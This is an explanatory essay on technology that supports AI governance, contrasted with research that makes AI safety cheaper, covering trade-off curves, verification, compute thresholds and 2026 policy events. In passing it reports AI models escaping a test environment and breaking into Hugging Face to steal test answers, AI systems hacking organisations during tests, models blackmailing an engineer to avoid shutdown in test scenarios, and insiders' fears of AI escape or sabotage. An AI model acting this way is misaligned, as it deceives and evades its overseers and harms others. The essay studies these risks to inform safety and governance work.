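# Technology that supports AI governance, and how it differs from making AI safety cheaper

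## The safety-performance trade-off and the tools governance needs

AI governance is the set of laws, agreements, institutions and company rules through which people make and enforce decisions about artificial intelligence. Much of it depends on engineering. A government that wants to restrict very large AI models needs a way to find out who is building them, and an inspector needs a way to examine a model without revealing the developer's secrets to a competitor. Engineers also work on the separate problem of making an AI system safer without making it much less useful. Both kinds of work can look like "technical AI safety", and the skills overlap, but inspection methods are tools for people other than the AI system's owner, who is the one to use better safety techniques.

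David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher then at the University of Cambridge, emphasized this distinction in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a December 2023 talk at the New Orleans Alignment Workshop. He started from the safety-performance trade-off, meaning that a developer who wants a safer system usually has to give up some useful performance. He complained that almost all the technical work people usually discuss tries to improve this trade-off, and said researchers should do "a lot more work that's trying to support governance".

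### The trade-off as a curve

Suppose a company puts an AI agent in charge of its servers. (An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks on its own, by running commands, editing files or sending messages.) Without checks, the agent takes 200 actions an hour. The company worries that it will delete something important, so an employee has to approve every action. A careful check takes a minute, which limits the agent to 60 actions an hour. As a compromise, the employee could check only the actions that change or delete data, say one in ten. That would take twenty minutes of each hour and hardly slow the agent down, but a harmful action that looks harmless would get through.

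Each of these arrangements is a point on a chart with safety on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical axis. The best performance that anyone knows how to get at each level of safety forms a curve that slopes down to the right. Economists would call this curve a Pareto frontier, which means that anyone on it can get more of one only by giving up some of the other.

Many real arrangements fall below the curve, and human review may be one of them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes people's tendency to over-rely on an automated system, even when they have contradictory information in front of them. An employee who has already clicked "approve" two hundred times that day is probably not reading closely. The company then pays for full review but gets only part of the protection, so the safety axis has to measure how many harmful actions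 reviewers stopped rather than how many approvals they gave.

If someone invents a filter that picks out risky actions more accurately, the employee checks fewer actions and catches more of the bad ones. Performance goes up at every level of safety, so the whole curve moves outward.

The company might instead keep the technology it has and go back to checking everything, perhaps because a rival's agent wiped a customer database last week. Without a new discovery, the curve stays where it was, and the manager's decision moves the company along it to a safer and slower point.

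Or suppose the review system starts keeping a record that nobody can alter and the company's insurer can read. The agent is as safe and as fast as before, but the insurer can now check whether the reviews took place, write a policy that depends on them, and refuse a claim if the employee skipped them. This gives the company a new reason to choose a safer point on the trade-off. A better filter alone would not, because the company could keep its old level of safety and take the whole gain as speed. How often competition pushes developers to do that is one of the main disagreements in this field.

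### How steep the curve is

Nobody has drawn the real trade-off curve for a modern AI system, and there are probably many such curves, since safety and performance each come in several forms. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey that Krueger co-wrote, collects the available evidence. Training an AI assistant to be harmless can make it less helpful. Safety training based on trial and error seems to hold up better in unfamiliar situations than training on worked examples, but it can make a model's answers less varied. The survey describes several "knobs" a developer can turn, including the system's interface (what it can observe and act on), its knowledge, and its agency. A model that knows little biology won't help anyone build a biological weapon, but it won't be much use to biologists. Telling an agent how to do a task, as well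 as what to achieve, rules out both unpleasant surprises and inventive solutions.

It is unclear whether these losses in performance are permanent. Image-recognition systems have shown a persistent trade-off between ordinary accuracy and resistance to deliberately misleading inputs. The evidence for language models is more mixed. Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model critiques its own answers against written principles, improved the trade-off by doing better than the standard method on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Other researchers cited in the survey argue that reliable safety will always require large sacrifices in performance.

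Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, has tried to derive the shape of the curve mathematically. Inside a language model, a piece of text becomes a long list of numbers, and many researchers think that concepts correspond to directions in the space those numbers describe. Young treats safety as one direction and a capability as another, with an angle α between them, and assumes that safety training can push the model's internal state only a limited distance B. The largest safety gain ΔS that goes with a given change in capability ΔC is then

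$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C\cos\alpha + \sin\alpha\sqrt{B^2 - \Delta_C^2}$$

At 90 degrees safety and capability have nothing to do with each other, and a developer can collect the whole gain B while leaving capability untouched. At 120 degrees they partly conflict. Leaving capability alone still yields 87% of the largest possible gain, but the last 13% costs a loss of capability equal to half of B. Below 90 degrees, some kinds of training improve both. (Young describes an angle of zero as the case where the trade-off is unavoidable. That looks like a slip, because on the paper's own definitions the equation then reads ΔS = ΔC, so the two rise together, and the head-on conflict comes at 180 degrees.)

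Young also divides the loss of capability into two parts. The first arises because a model has to fit many concepts into limited space, so some directions overlap by accident. This part shrinks as models get larger, provided the number of capabilities at stake grows more slowly than the model does. The second comes from overlaps in the subject matter itself, which increasing the model's size doesn't remove. The theory covers only small adjustments to one layer of a model, and it holds only if its assumption about directions is correct. Its prediction can be tested by measuring the capability lost on each task in models of increasing size and checking which losses fade.

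The cost of safety may also change as AI improves. An essay on *safety tax functions* treats this cost as a function of the system's capability, with a fixed rate as one special case. It proposes measuring both safety and capability by the money or researcher-months needed to reach each level, so that a constant rate means a constant ratio between the resources needed for safety and those needed for capability.

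### Costs that stay, and the trouble with "alignment tax"

Krueger cares more about trade-offs outside the model, which Young's equation doesn't cover. In the talk he showed a set of trade-offs that he expected to persist, and singled out keeping a human in the loop, as the company with the server agent does. This sacrifices more speed as the systems get faster. An organisation takes weeks to discuss its results and decide what to do next, while an AI system that feeds its output straight back into its own development could take milliseconds. Krueger compared this with the "hardware overhang", a familiar argument against pausing AI development, which holds that chips would pile up during the pause and progress would jump when it ended. He thought the jump from taking people out of the loop would be far larger.

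Many of the other lasting trade-offs concern assurance, the work of finding out whether a system is safe. Assurance is different from alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users want. This difference is also why Krueger hates the phrase "alignment tax", a common name for the performance a developer gives up. The phrase suggests that a developer can get an aligned system just by giving up some performance. It has also led people to announce a "negative alignment tax" whenever training a model to behave well makes it more useful. Krueger objects that this leaves out many of the trade-offs, especially in assurance. *Foundational Challenges* adds that the phrase conflates safety with alignment. An AI system could obey its owner perfectly and still be dangerous because of who the owner is. Krueger illustrated this by asking his audience what would happen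 if Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, woke up a million times smarter the next day.

In a later post, *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger applies this to companies' public statements. He writes that when a company calls its model aligned, it means that the model seems aligned to the company. Outsiders have no particular reason to accept the company's judgment, even if alignment research improves.

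Outsiders also have reasons to be suspicious. A developer keeps the profits from its system, while a catastrophe would harm everyone, so safety is a common good that each developer has too little incentive to supply. Krueger thinks that improving alignment could make things worse for a while. Nobody deploys a badly aligned system, because it is useless. A somewhat better one is useful enough that its developer has a strong incentive to release it, even though it is still not trustworthy. He calls this period the "ditch of danger". His argument is based on incentives and he offered no data for it, but it would explain why a developer's own progress on safety might not reassure anyone else.

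### Technical AI governance

The idea of a separate kind of technical work is a little older than the talk. *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes work that helps mainly by improving the chances that governance succeeds, rather than by making progress on technical safety problems. Its examples include devices on network switches that could spot very large training runs, and equipment that could find hidden data centres (the buildings that house AI computers) by their heat. The post includes one expert's estimate that the equivalent of 8 to 15 people were then doing such work full-time with large-scale AI risks in mind.

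In *Position*, a paper on the research and talent that AI governance lacks, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) later formally defined the field as the development and deployment of "technical tools, methods, and techniques for supporting effective AI governance", plus the analysis that motivates and informs their use. They describe three tasks for which governments need technical help.

- Informing policy means finding out what AI systems can do, what they can't, and where they are heading. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, largely for this.
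- Operationalising policy means turning a goal into a requirement that somebody can check, such as a definition of a "high-risk" system. Reuel and colleagues point to the Boeing 737 crashes as a warning. Engineers at the US aviation regulator did not fully understand the flight-control software involved, so it ended up in a low-risk category and escaped closer scrutiny.
- Enforcing policy means catching people who break the rules. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the developer must then notify the European Commission. In 2024, as the paper points out, no method existed to verify that anyone was training a large model at all. The Commission had to hope that the developer would get in touch.

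The longer catalogue, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024), distinguishes technical AI governance from the rest of AI safety, saying that it "is not aimed at directly improving the safety of AI systems". The paper sorts tools by what they let people do (assess, gain access, verify, secure, and so on) and by whether they apply to data, computing power, models or systems already in use.

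### Compute, chips and evidence

The European rule counts compute, the computing power used to build or run an AI system. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, roughly one addition or multiplication. A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which a rule applies.

Developers get their compute from AI chips, which are processors specialised for the vast amount of simple arithmetic that large models need. A chip used by leading developers in 2024 could perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and a large project might keep it at 40% of that. At that rate, ten thousand chips would take about a month to perform 10²⁵ operations. Those chips cost hundreds of millions of dollars and need a large building with its own high-capacity power supply. Compute appeals to regulators mostly because it requires equipment on this scale, whereas the other ingredients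 of AI, data and ideas, can be stored on a memory stick.

AI chips are used mainly for training and inference. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine how it behaves, and inference runs the finished model to produce answers. Rules may treat the two very differently, but the same chips can do both. Reuel and colleagues' position paper lists telling the two uses apart from the outside as an open research topic.

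*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) states that compute is only a stand-in for danger. An ideal agreement might allow a system only after someone had argued convincingly that it was safe, but the science of AI safety is too undeveloped for countries to negotiate over such arguments, so the paper falls back on compute thresholds for training. It also assumes that well-resourced states will try to cheat and that governments will want to check on one another rather than rely on goodwill.

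That checking is called verification. It means producing evidence that a party has kept a rule, strong enough to convince someone who doesn't trust that party. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) uses the terms "prover" and "verifier", from computer security. The prover is the company or government whose compliance is in question, and the verifier is the government body or third party that checks it. Verification doesn't include enforcement. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites, but when a country appears to be cheating, it mostly reports this to the UN Security Council and leaves the response to states.

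Many proposals for AI use two building blocks. The first is a commitment, a short digital fingerprint of some data. The prover runs a file through a standard mathematical function, which returns a string of perhaps 64 characters, and gives the string to the verifier. The string reveals nothing useful about a large secret file such as a model's weights, but changing a single number in the file would produce a completely different string. If the verifier sees the file a year later, it can recompute the fingerprint to check whether the prover has altered the file, but it can't tell from this whether the file was genuine to begin with.

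An attestation is a signed statement from a piece of hardware about its identity and the software it is running. The chip signs the statement with a secret key that the manufacturer placed inside it, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The verifier no longer has to trust the chip's owner, but does have to trust the manufacturer and believe that the owner hasn't extracted the key.

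### A test for telling the two apart

Most tools can be sorted fairly quickly by asking who, besides the developer, can do something new because the tool exists. Simply benefiting from the tool doesn't count. A safer chatbot benefits its users but gives them no new way to check or enforce anything.

| Tool | What the developer gets | Who else can do something new | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|---|
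| Cheaper alignment training | The same good behaviour for less lost performance | Nobody | Trade-off |
| Refusal safeguards, which make a model decline dangerous requests | Less misuse, and some annoyed customers | Nobody, unless outsiders can test them | Mostly trade-off |
| Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings | A way to find hidden faults | An auditor with access to the model's internals | Both |
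| Capability evaluations, tests of what a model can do | Warning of dangerous abilities | A regulator whose rules depend on those abilities, if it can trust the results | Both |
| Chip location checks | Little | An export authority that wants to know where a chip went after its sale | Governance |
| Proofs of inference, evidence that a particular model produced a particular output | A way to back up its claims | A customer or inspector who suspects a substitution | Governance |

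A technique marked "both" can serve either purpose, depending on how it is used. For example, a developer might privately test whether its model can help design a pathogen, then publish a summary. The developer learns something, but everyone else can only decide whether to believe the summary. If a public institute runs the same test with its own access to the model, a regulator can act on the result. Even then, the developer could submit one model for testing and sell another. A commitment to the tested model's weights would help if there were some way to check that the model on sale has the same fingerprint. A research group with a new evaluation can therefore ask what a sceptical outsider would need in order to rely on it, and the answer will usually involve access and secrecy.

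Interpretability and AI control work the same way. AI control is a set of methods for constraining AI systems that may not be trustworthy. The 2022 forum post gave a list of governance work, to which its author later added AI control and evaluations. Reuel and colleagues address the overlap in a footnote to their catalogue, which says they consider measures that directly improve safety only where those measures also support governance.

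Measuring the trade-off curve is also useful to both developers and regulators. Developers can use the measurements to design better products, and regulators can use them to set a standard and to judge whether a company is telling the truth when it calls that standard unaffordable.

Some tools that look like governance technology fail the test. For example, a chip that reports its location only to its owner gives outsiders no information. Others pass it in worrying ways. Reuel and colleagues warn in the catalogue that hardware that lets a government see the largest private AI projects could also help it spy on individuals who use the same chips legitimately. A software engineer who had moved into AI policy raised a similar concern in the comments on the 2022 forum post, asking who would wield these tools and how they would use them responsibly.

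## The case for building technology that supports governance

People who favour governance technology usually start from Krueger's point that safety is a common good, which each developer has too little incentive to supply. Developers supply too little of it even when it is fairly cheap.

Suppose an AI accident could do $10 trillion of damage and the developer is worth $1 trillion. Lawsuits and lost business can take everything the developer has but no more, so it bears at most a tenth of the damage. A precaution that removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of the accident is worth $10 billion to the world and $1 billion to the developer. If it costs $3 billion, the developer turns it down. If researchers cut the cost to $500 million, the developer buys it, which is a real gain. But the next precaution might also cost $500 million and remove only a one-in-ten-thousand chance. That is worth $1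 billion to the world and $100 million to the developer, so the developer skips it.

More generally, let x be the amount of safety the company buys, p(x) the chance of a catastrophe, H the harm it would do and s the share of that harm the company bears. Write the cost of safety as kC(x), where research lowers k. A company that looks only at its own costs keeps buying until

$$\frac{C'(x)}{-p'(x)} = \frac{sH}{k}$$

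The left side is the price of removing the next bit of risk, before any research lowers it. It rises with x because the company makes the cheapest reductions first. For a given H, the right side depends only on the ratio of s to k, so halving the price of safety moves the company as far as doubling its share of the harm. If s is a tenth, researchers have to make safety ten times cheaper to get the company to the level that was best for everyone at the old price, and the lower price makes the best level higher still.

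So cheaper safety does help, and a company has no financial reason to refuse a precaution that costs nothing. At any other price, though, the company stops too early unless somebody raises s. Fines, insurance premiums, lawsuits and lost customers all raise it, but they depend on outsiders being able to tell a careful company from a careless one, which governance technology can help them do. The algebra leaves out rivals, who may punish a company for being slow, and executives who care about more than money and don't want to die in a catastrophe themselves.

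### Steinhardt's third path

Jacob Steinhardt makes the case in detail in his essay *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance*. According to his profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he teaches statistics and computer science at Berkeley and runs Transluce, a non-profit lab that builds tools for understanding AI systems.

The essay is for engineers who ask him what to do if they think governance is important. Many of them consider alignment research or safeguards. Steinhardt replies that such work does little to change the incentives around AI development. Without pressure from outside, the company's leaders decide how much of it to use, and commercial competition largely decides what the leaders want. Other engineers think of going into politics, where they would give up their main advantage to compete with experienced operators in a crowded field. He recommends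 a third path, building technology that changes what people know about AI, what they gain or lose by their behaviour, and what options they have. For people with strong technical skills he calls this "the most leveraged thing you can do". (Transluce builds this kind of technology, and the essay invites readers to apply there, among other places.)

He thinks technology has driven governance by measuring things and by making good behaviour cheaper. His evidence comes from climate change, food safety and COVID-19. Climate change, like AI, does harm today and risks much worse harm later. Food companies can profit by exploiting people's appetites, much as an AI developer can by training a chatbot to flatter its users.

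### How well the history holds up

Methane is invisible, so an oil or gas site can leak a lot of it without anyone noticing. Regulators used to rely largely on companies' estimates, which often came from counting valves and pumps and multiplying by a typical leak rate. But methane absorbs particular wavelengths of infrared light, so satellites can detect a plume, and those with sharper instruments can trace it to a single site. Satellites can therefore measure leaks in countries that would never admit an inspector.

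Steinhardt writes that this led the European Union to require satellite-verified standards for fuel imports, and that operators now repair major leaks within days of detection. Both claims are a little overstated. The EU's 2024 methane regulation does cover imports, but it relies mainly on producers' own measurements, which independent verifiers check, and uses satellites to find very large leaks. Some operators do act quickly, but the UN Environment Programme, which passes satellite alerts to governments and companies, reported in 2024 that only about 1% of its alerts had drawn a response. A year later, the figure was about 12%.

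His example from the car industry is the chassis dynamometer, a sort of treadmill for cars whose rollers imitate the resistance of a road. Dynamometers were decades old by 1975, when Congress passed US fuel-economy standards that first applied to 1978 models. The fixed driving schedule, which the Environmental Protection Agency already used for exhaust tests, was more important. It let two laboratories test the same car and get comparable numbers, so Congress could set a miles-per-gallon requirement in law and the government could fine a manufacturer whose cars fell short on average. Manufacturers still run most of the tests themselves, and the agency repeats a fraction of them.

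Companies can also cheat on a fixed test. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect when they were being tested and switch on their full pollution controls only then. Researchers exposed this by measuring exhaust on the open road. Anyone who tests AI models has to worry about the same kind of cheating.

Steinhardt says genetic sequencing made it possible to attribute outbreaks of food poisoning, although a less precise method already existed. From 1996, American laboratories compared bacteria from different patients using a cruder genetic fingerprint, but unrelated strains sometimes looked alike. Sequencing shows differences of a few letters in the whole genome. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention began sequencing *Listeria* from every patient it could in 2013. Investigators traced one *Listeria* outbreak to a particular food in the year before sequencing began, and nine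 in its second year. They could now recognise an outbreak from a handful of cases scattered over several states, then match the bacteria to a swab from one factory's floor. This is probably the clearest of his examples, because the agencies could act on the information immediately.

Cheap solar power works differently, because it can cut emissions without any rule about carbon. The price of panels fell by roughly 90% in the 2010s, and a power company could then choose the cleaner plant because it was cheaper. Steinhardt calls cheap wind and solar "probably the largest driver" of lower carbon dioxide emissions. That claim is hard to establish. In the United States, for example, the Energy Information Administration attributes more than half of the savings in power-station emissions between 2005 and 2019 to the switch from coal to gas. Governance also drove the technology at least as much as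 the reverse, since governments paid for much of the fall in price. Germany guaranteed solar producers a high price for their electricity from 2000, and China subsidised the factories.

The measurement cases mostly hold up when checked, in that each new instrument let people do something useful that they couldn't do before, or couldn't do well. But the list includes only successes. Steinhardt credits the Keeling curve, the continuous record of carbon dioxide in the air, as a foundation of climate policy. Charles Keeling began the record in 1958, but countries didn't agree on binding limits to their emissions until 1997. In the car and food cases, an agency with the legal power to act on the data already existed.

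### Cheaper oversight and cheaper safety

Steinhardt's essay is hard to use against ordinary safety research, because about half of its historical evidence supports that kind of work, which he asks engineers to look beyond. His examples of the second mechanism, lower cost, are solar panels, pasteurised milk, vaccines and electric cars. None of these helps anyone inspect anything. Like the better filter for the company with the server agent, they made the safer or cleaner choice less of a sacrifice, which moved the trade-off curve outward.

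For AI, Steinhardt gets around this problem by applying the cost argument mainly to oversight. Part of the cost of oversight is labour. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, often spends person-months on a single set of tests, because it has to pay people to attempt the same tasks for comparison, run many trials and work out by hand why the agents failed. Transluce's tool Docent speeds up the analysis of these failures. Steinhardt hopes the price of testing will fall with use, as the price of solar panels did, until thorough testing is so cheap that customers and liability worries make it standard practice.

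A company that shows an auditor its model's weights, training data or logs also risks leaking them to a competitor. Steinhardt suggests secure enclaves, which are protected areas inside a computer where an auditor could run tests without being able to copy the weights, and cryptographic proofs about how a company trained its model. If these work, a company can no longer cite trade secrets to refuse an audit.

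The distinction makes sense because a developer can use the savings from a cheaper safeguard to move faster, while a cheaper audit lets others check whether it has. But the essay never explains why cheaper safeguards couldn't make AI safe the way pasteurisation made milk safe. The reason may be that a family that buys pasteurised milk protects itself from typhoid, so it will pay a little extra. Solar power mostly protects strangers, and it took off once it beat coal on price. A safeguard against an AI catastrophe also mostly protects strangers, so it would have to make the product better or cheaper before the market would spread it unaided. Some safeguards will do that, but there is no reason to expect it of expensive ones, such as waiting months for a review.

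### What to measure

For AI itself, Steinhardt puts measurement first. He cites METR's finding that the length of task an agent can complete alone, measured by the time a person would need, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. He also cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that the compute used to train leading models grew four to five times a year. Such rapid growth makes it difficult to rely on a fixed legal threshold. At that rate, a developer whose largest model used a tenth of the compute specified in the European rule would cross the threshold in about a year and a half.

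He would also like public scores for bad model behaviour such as flattery and deception. Developers already compete on leaderboards and advertise their rankings, and he thinks standard scores could make good behaviour a selling point, as official mileage figures did for fuel economy. He also worries that regulators have trouble comparing companies' test results under existing laws. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, call for developers to test their models but largely let them decide how. The earlier post *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* gave a broader list that also included forecasting AI progress and protecting model weights from theft.

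Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, argues that the ability to check AI is falling further behind what AI can do, and calls this gap "verification asymmetry". Jake Taylor established the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and now runs an AI company. He mentions news from the summer of 2026 that AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had hacked other organisations during tests, which caused alarm, and that an OpenAI system had produced new mathematics, with proofs that any expert could check. He wants public, standard tests for powerful AI systems in general. Mathematics is a very high standard for such tests, because most questions about an AI system's behaviour can't be settled by proof.

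### Pacing the Frontier

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement asking the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier". They warned that the companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than anyone could understand or control it. Governments and companies might need "the option to buy time", they wrote, but each is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist.

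The statement had 1,134 signatures on the day of publication, 28 July, and Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed it as companies (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). By the next day it had more than 1,200 signatures (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

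The timing probably helped, because a week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test.

The statement does not call for a slowdown now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause" but wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support. Individual signatories differ. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in his comment that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

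The statement is useful evidence for the governance view because its signatories know the companies from the inside, and they say that competition stops a company from slowing down alone. It is weaker evidence about tools, because it doesn't name any and a company may well like the idea of rules that bind its rivals.

In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define "pacing" as controlling when AI above a specified level of capability gets built in a given jurisdiction, which requires somebody to measure that level. They suggest that the United States might start by pacing its own AI development. Chinese companies learn from American models and may steal them, so slower American progress would slow China too.

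*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes that every leading company give a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, as some bank supervisors have. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. Amodei calls this the key step for making any promise to slow down verifiable, and committed Anthropic to it whatever its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common limits with government help, and the US would seek an agreement with China. The first step depends more on giving evaluators desks and security passes than on new technology. An agreement with China would require much more new technology, because neither country is likely to let the other's inspectors work in its laboratories like employees.

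### The response in Washington

The US government has moved towards voluntary checks at home and has so far resisted slowing AI development. By mid-September, President Trump was rejecting calls for a slowdown because he saw AI as a contest with China, according to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. His administration also drew up a framework under which companies share previews of powerful new models with the government before release, as CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. In mid-October the government had still not published the framework, so outsiders could not judge how well officials could examine the models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that it was also unclear which models the framework covered.

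On 29 September the White House announced an accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei signed it and told reporters it was only "a start". Under the accord, the companies accept that outsiders should check on them, but a moral obligation does little to make a company bear more of the harm it might cause.

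A hotline with China for reporting AI incidents is the closest thing to the international effort in the July request. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November, Amodei (2026) praises the White House for steps towards this hotline and asks for legislation that would require outside evaluators and limit how fast AI can improve itself.

This record counts against Steinhardt's claim that voters and policymakers already want to regulate AI and mainly lack the means. The US president didn't want to slow AI down that autumn, and better measurement might not have changed his mind. Steinhardt's best reply is that engineers should build auditing systems in advance. He expects AI to cause some disruption that suddenly makes new rules possible, probably sooner than many people think, and the few weeks when politicians are paying attention would be too short to build and test such a system.

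## The case for making safety cheaper for developers

A government that doesn't want to slow AI down has limited use for tools that inspect it. A cheaper safeguard can do some good in the meantime, because a developer can install it without waiting for a law. Much of Buck Shlegeris's research is based on this idea. He runs Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to get useful work safely from AI systems that may not be trustworthy. His June 2026 post *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* explains when this approach makes sense and when it doesn't.

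### Safety techniques and the safety budget

Shlegeris's model uses the trade-off curve, with "usefulness" in place of performance. Developers can get more safety through better safety techniques, which move the curve outward, or through a larger safety budget, which moves them along it. The budget is how much usefulness a developer is willing to sacrifice. A developer with a small budget would use safeguards that sacrifice little usefulness, while one with a very large budget might not train or release a model at all.

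The model works best for what he calls the "rushed reasonable developer", a company that agrees with the safety researcher about the risks but can't take its time, perhaps because a reckless competitor is a year behind. The rush, at least, is realistic. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) reports that industry insiders said the race for AI supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with safety.

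Suppose the company can accept a delay of eight weeks. Each safety measure takes eight weeks and removes a fifth of whatever risk its AI still poses, so the company has time for one. If researchers cut the time per measure to two weeks, the company has time for four, which together remove 59% of the risk (1 − 0.8⁴). If it instead gets another eight weeks but keeps the old techniques, it has time for two and removes 36%. With both the faster techniques and the extra time, it has time for eight and removes 83%. Real measures overlap, so the later ones would each remove less than a fifth of the remaining risk.

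The developer may use some of the saved time to move faster. That is less worrying than usual, because this developer speeds up only if it thinks doing so will reduce the total danger from its own AI and its competitor's.

A developer like this already spends what it thinks is right, so pressing it to spend more won't help unless it has misjudged the risk. But its budget can grow if its circumstances improve. Shlegeris points out the awkward consequence that capability research can increase the safety budget, because a company with a longer lead can use more of that lead for caution. He thinks the effect is weaker than it sounds, since advances leak to rivals through products, new employees, parties and hacking.

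A company may be able to put more compute into safety without giving up its lead. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. If the lab takes the extra compute for safety from its customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. In a version of the model where full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, doing this early cuts the chance to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also slowed capability research lowered it further by less than a percentage point or so. These percentages depend on assumed inputs and aren't forecasts.

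Shlegeris also considers a company that cares much less about the risks than the researcher does. Its staff may still have some leverage, for example because they can threaten to quit. If the managers will give up a certain amount of usefulness to keep them, and the staff choose what to ask for, they will ask for the measures that add the most safety within that limit. Techniques that sacrifice less usefulness let the staff get more safety with the same leverage.

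### What a few insiders can do

Shlegeris described an even less promising company in an earlier post, *Ten people on the inside* (2025). Ten employees are seriously worried that the company's AI will escape or sabotage its work, while everyone else claims to care but does little about it. The ten have little influence, but in a loosely run company they can do a fair amount without asking permission. They have perhaps 3% of the company's compute. Anything that makes a colleague's job harder won't last, so their team has to handle the complicated parts of a safeguard itself, for instance by having one AI read through another's logs.

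They can also get help from outside, where many more people share their concerns. Researchers elsewhere can develop and test a technique so that the ten only have to install it. In 2025, Anthropic's safety team encouraged this kind of work with *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a list of problems whose solutions AI developers would find useful.

A commenter with experience at Google objected that "approximately zero useful things" can be done without disturbing anyone else's work, because even getting information from another team means bothering someone. He made a partial exception for checking logs after the fact. He also thought 0.3% of the compute was more realistic, but still enough to be useful. Shlegeris wrote in 2026 that he had become less keen on this plan and more interested in pushing companies to make bigger sacrifices.

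There is better evidence that cost affects which safeguards a company can use. Anthropic built a filter against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving dangerous help. According to Anthropic, the filter raised compute costs by 23.7% and made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes the filter's replacement, acknowledges that the added compute and refusals made the old filter less practical to deploy. In the new system, a quick check runs on every conversation and sends only the suspicious ones to a slower, more careful check. If the careful check costs 100 times as much as the quick one, and the quick one flags 2% of conversations, the average cost falls from 100 units to 3. The actual system cost a fortieth as much to run as the baseline classifier it was compared with, and refused 0.05% of real traffic.

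Training can get cheaper too. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes efforts to stop Anthropic's models from doing things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown in fictional test scenarios. Training on 3 million tokens (fragments of text) of conversations about users' ethical dilemmas produced the same improvement as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. Anthropic has since used methods from this research in training its products.

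These savings considerably strengthen the case for cheaper safety. In the algebra of the previous section, making safety ten times cheaper has the same effect on a company as making it bear ten times as much of the harm it might cause. Researchers have now made particular safety measures 28 and 40 times cheaper, and it is hard to think of a law that would multiply a company's liability by that much. But each of these measures is only a small part of what safety costs, and nobody has achieved similar savings on keeping a human in the loop or waiting for the results of a long test.

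A company may not have to pay the larger costs on every task. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* (Gooen, 2026) suggests reserving expensive, specialised agents for the small share of tasks, under 1%, that could lead to a catastrophe. If safe agents cost ten times as much as ordinary ones and handle 1% of otherwise similar tasks, the total bill rises by 9%. The company would still need a reliable way to recognise the dangerous tasks.

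Regulators need this research as well. Lawmakers can demand a result before anyone knows how to achieve it, as Congress did in 1970 when it ordered carmakers to cut exhaust pollution by about 90%. The carmakers won delays, and met much of the demand only after they started fitting catalytic converters. An AI developer can't obey an order to prevent jailbreaks until somebody invents a filter that works, and a regulator can more easily insist on the filter if it is cheap. A pause in AI development would also do more good if researchers had promising safety work to do during it.

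People close to the work disagree about how far it can go. A 2025 essay on Anthropic's alignment blog argued that, with agents at roughly the level of human experts, developers could almost entirely remove the risk of unwittingly giving misaligned agents the chance to do severe harm. They could do this by improving and combining existing safeguards, even without further breakthroughs. Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, discussed much more powerful systems in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He expected current fixes to help for the next few generations of models, but said no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

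### Automated alignment research

AI may also make safety techniques cheaper to discover. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used AI agents to fix ten faults in small open models, which anyone can download and retrain. The faults included deception, flattery, inventing facts, revealing personal information and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Anthropic published the study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, in August 2026.

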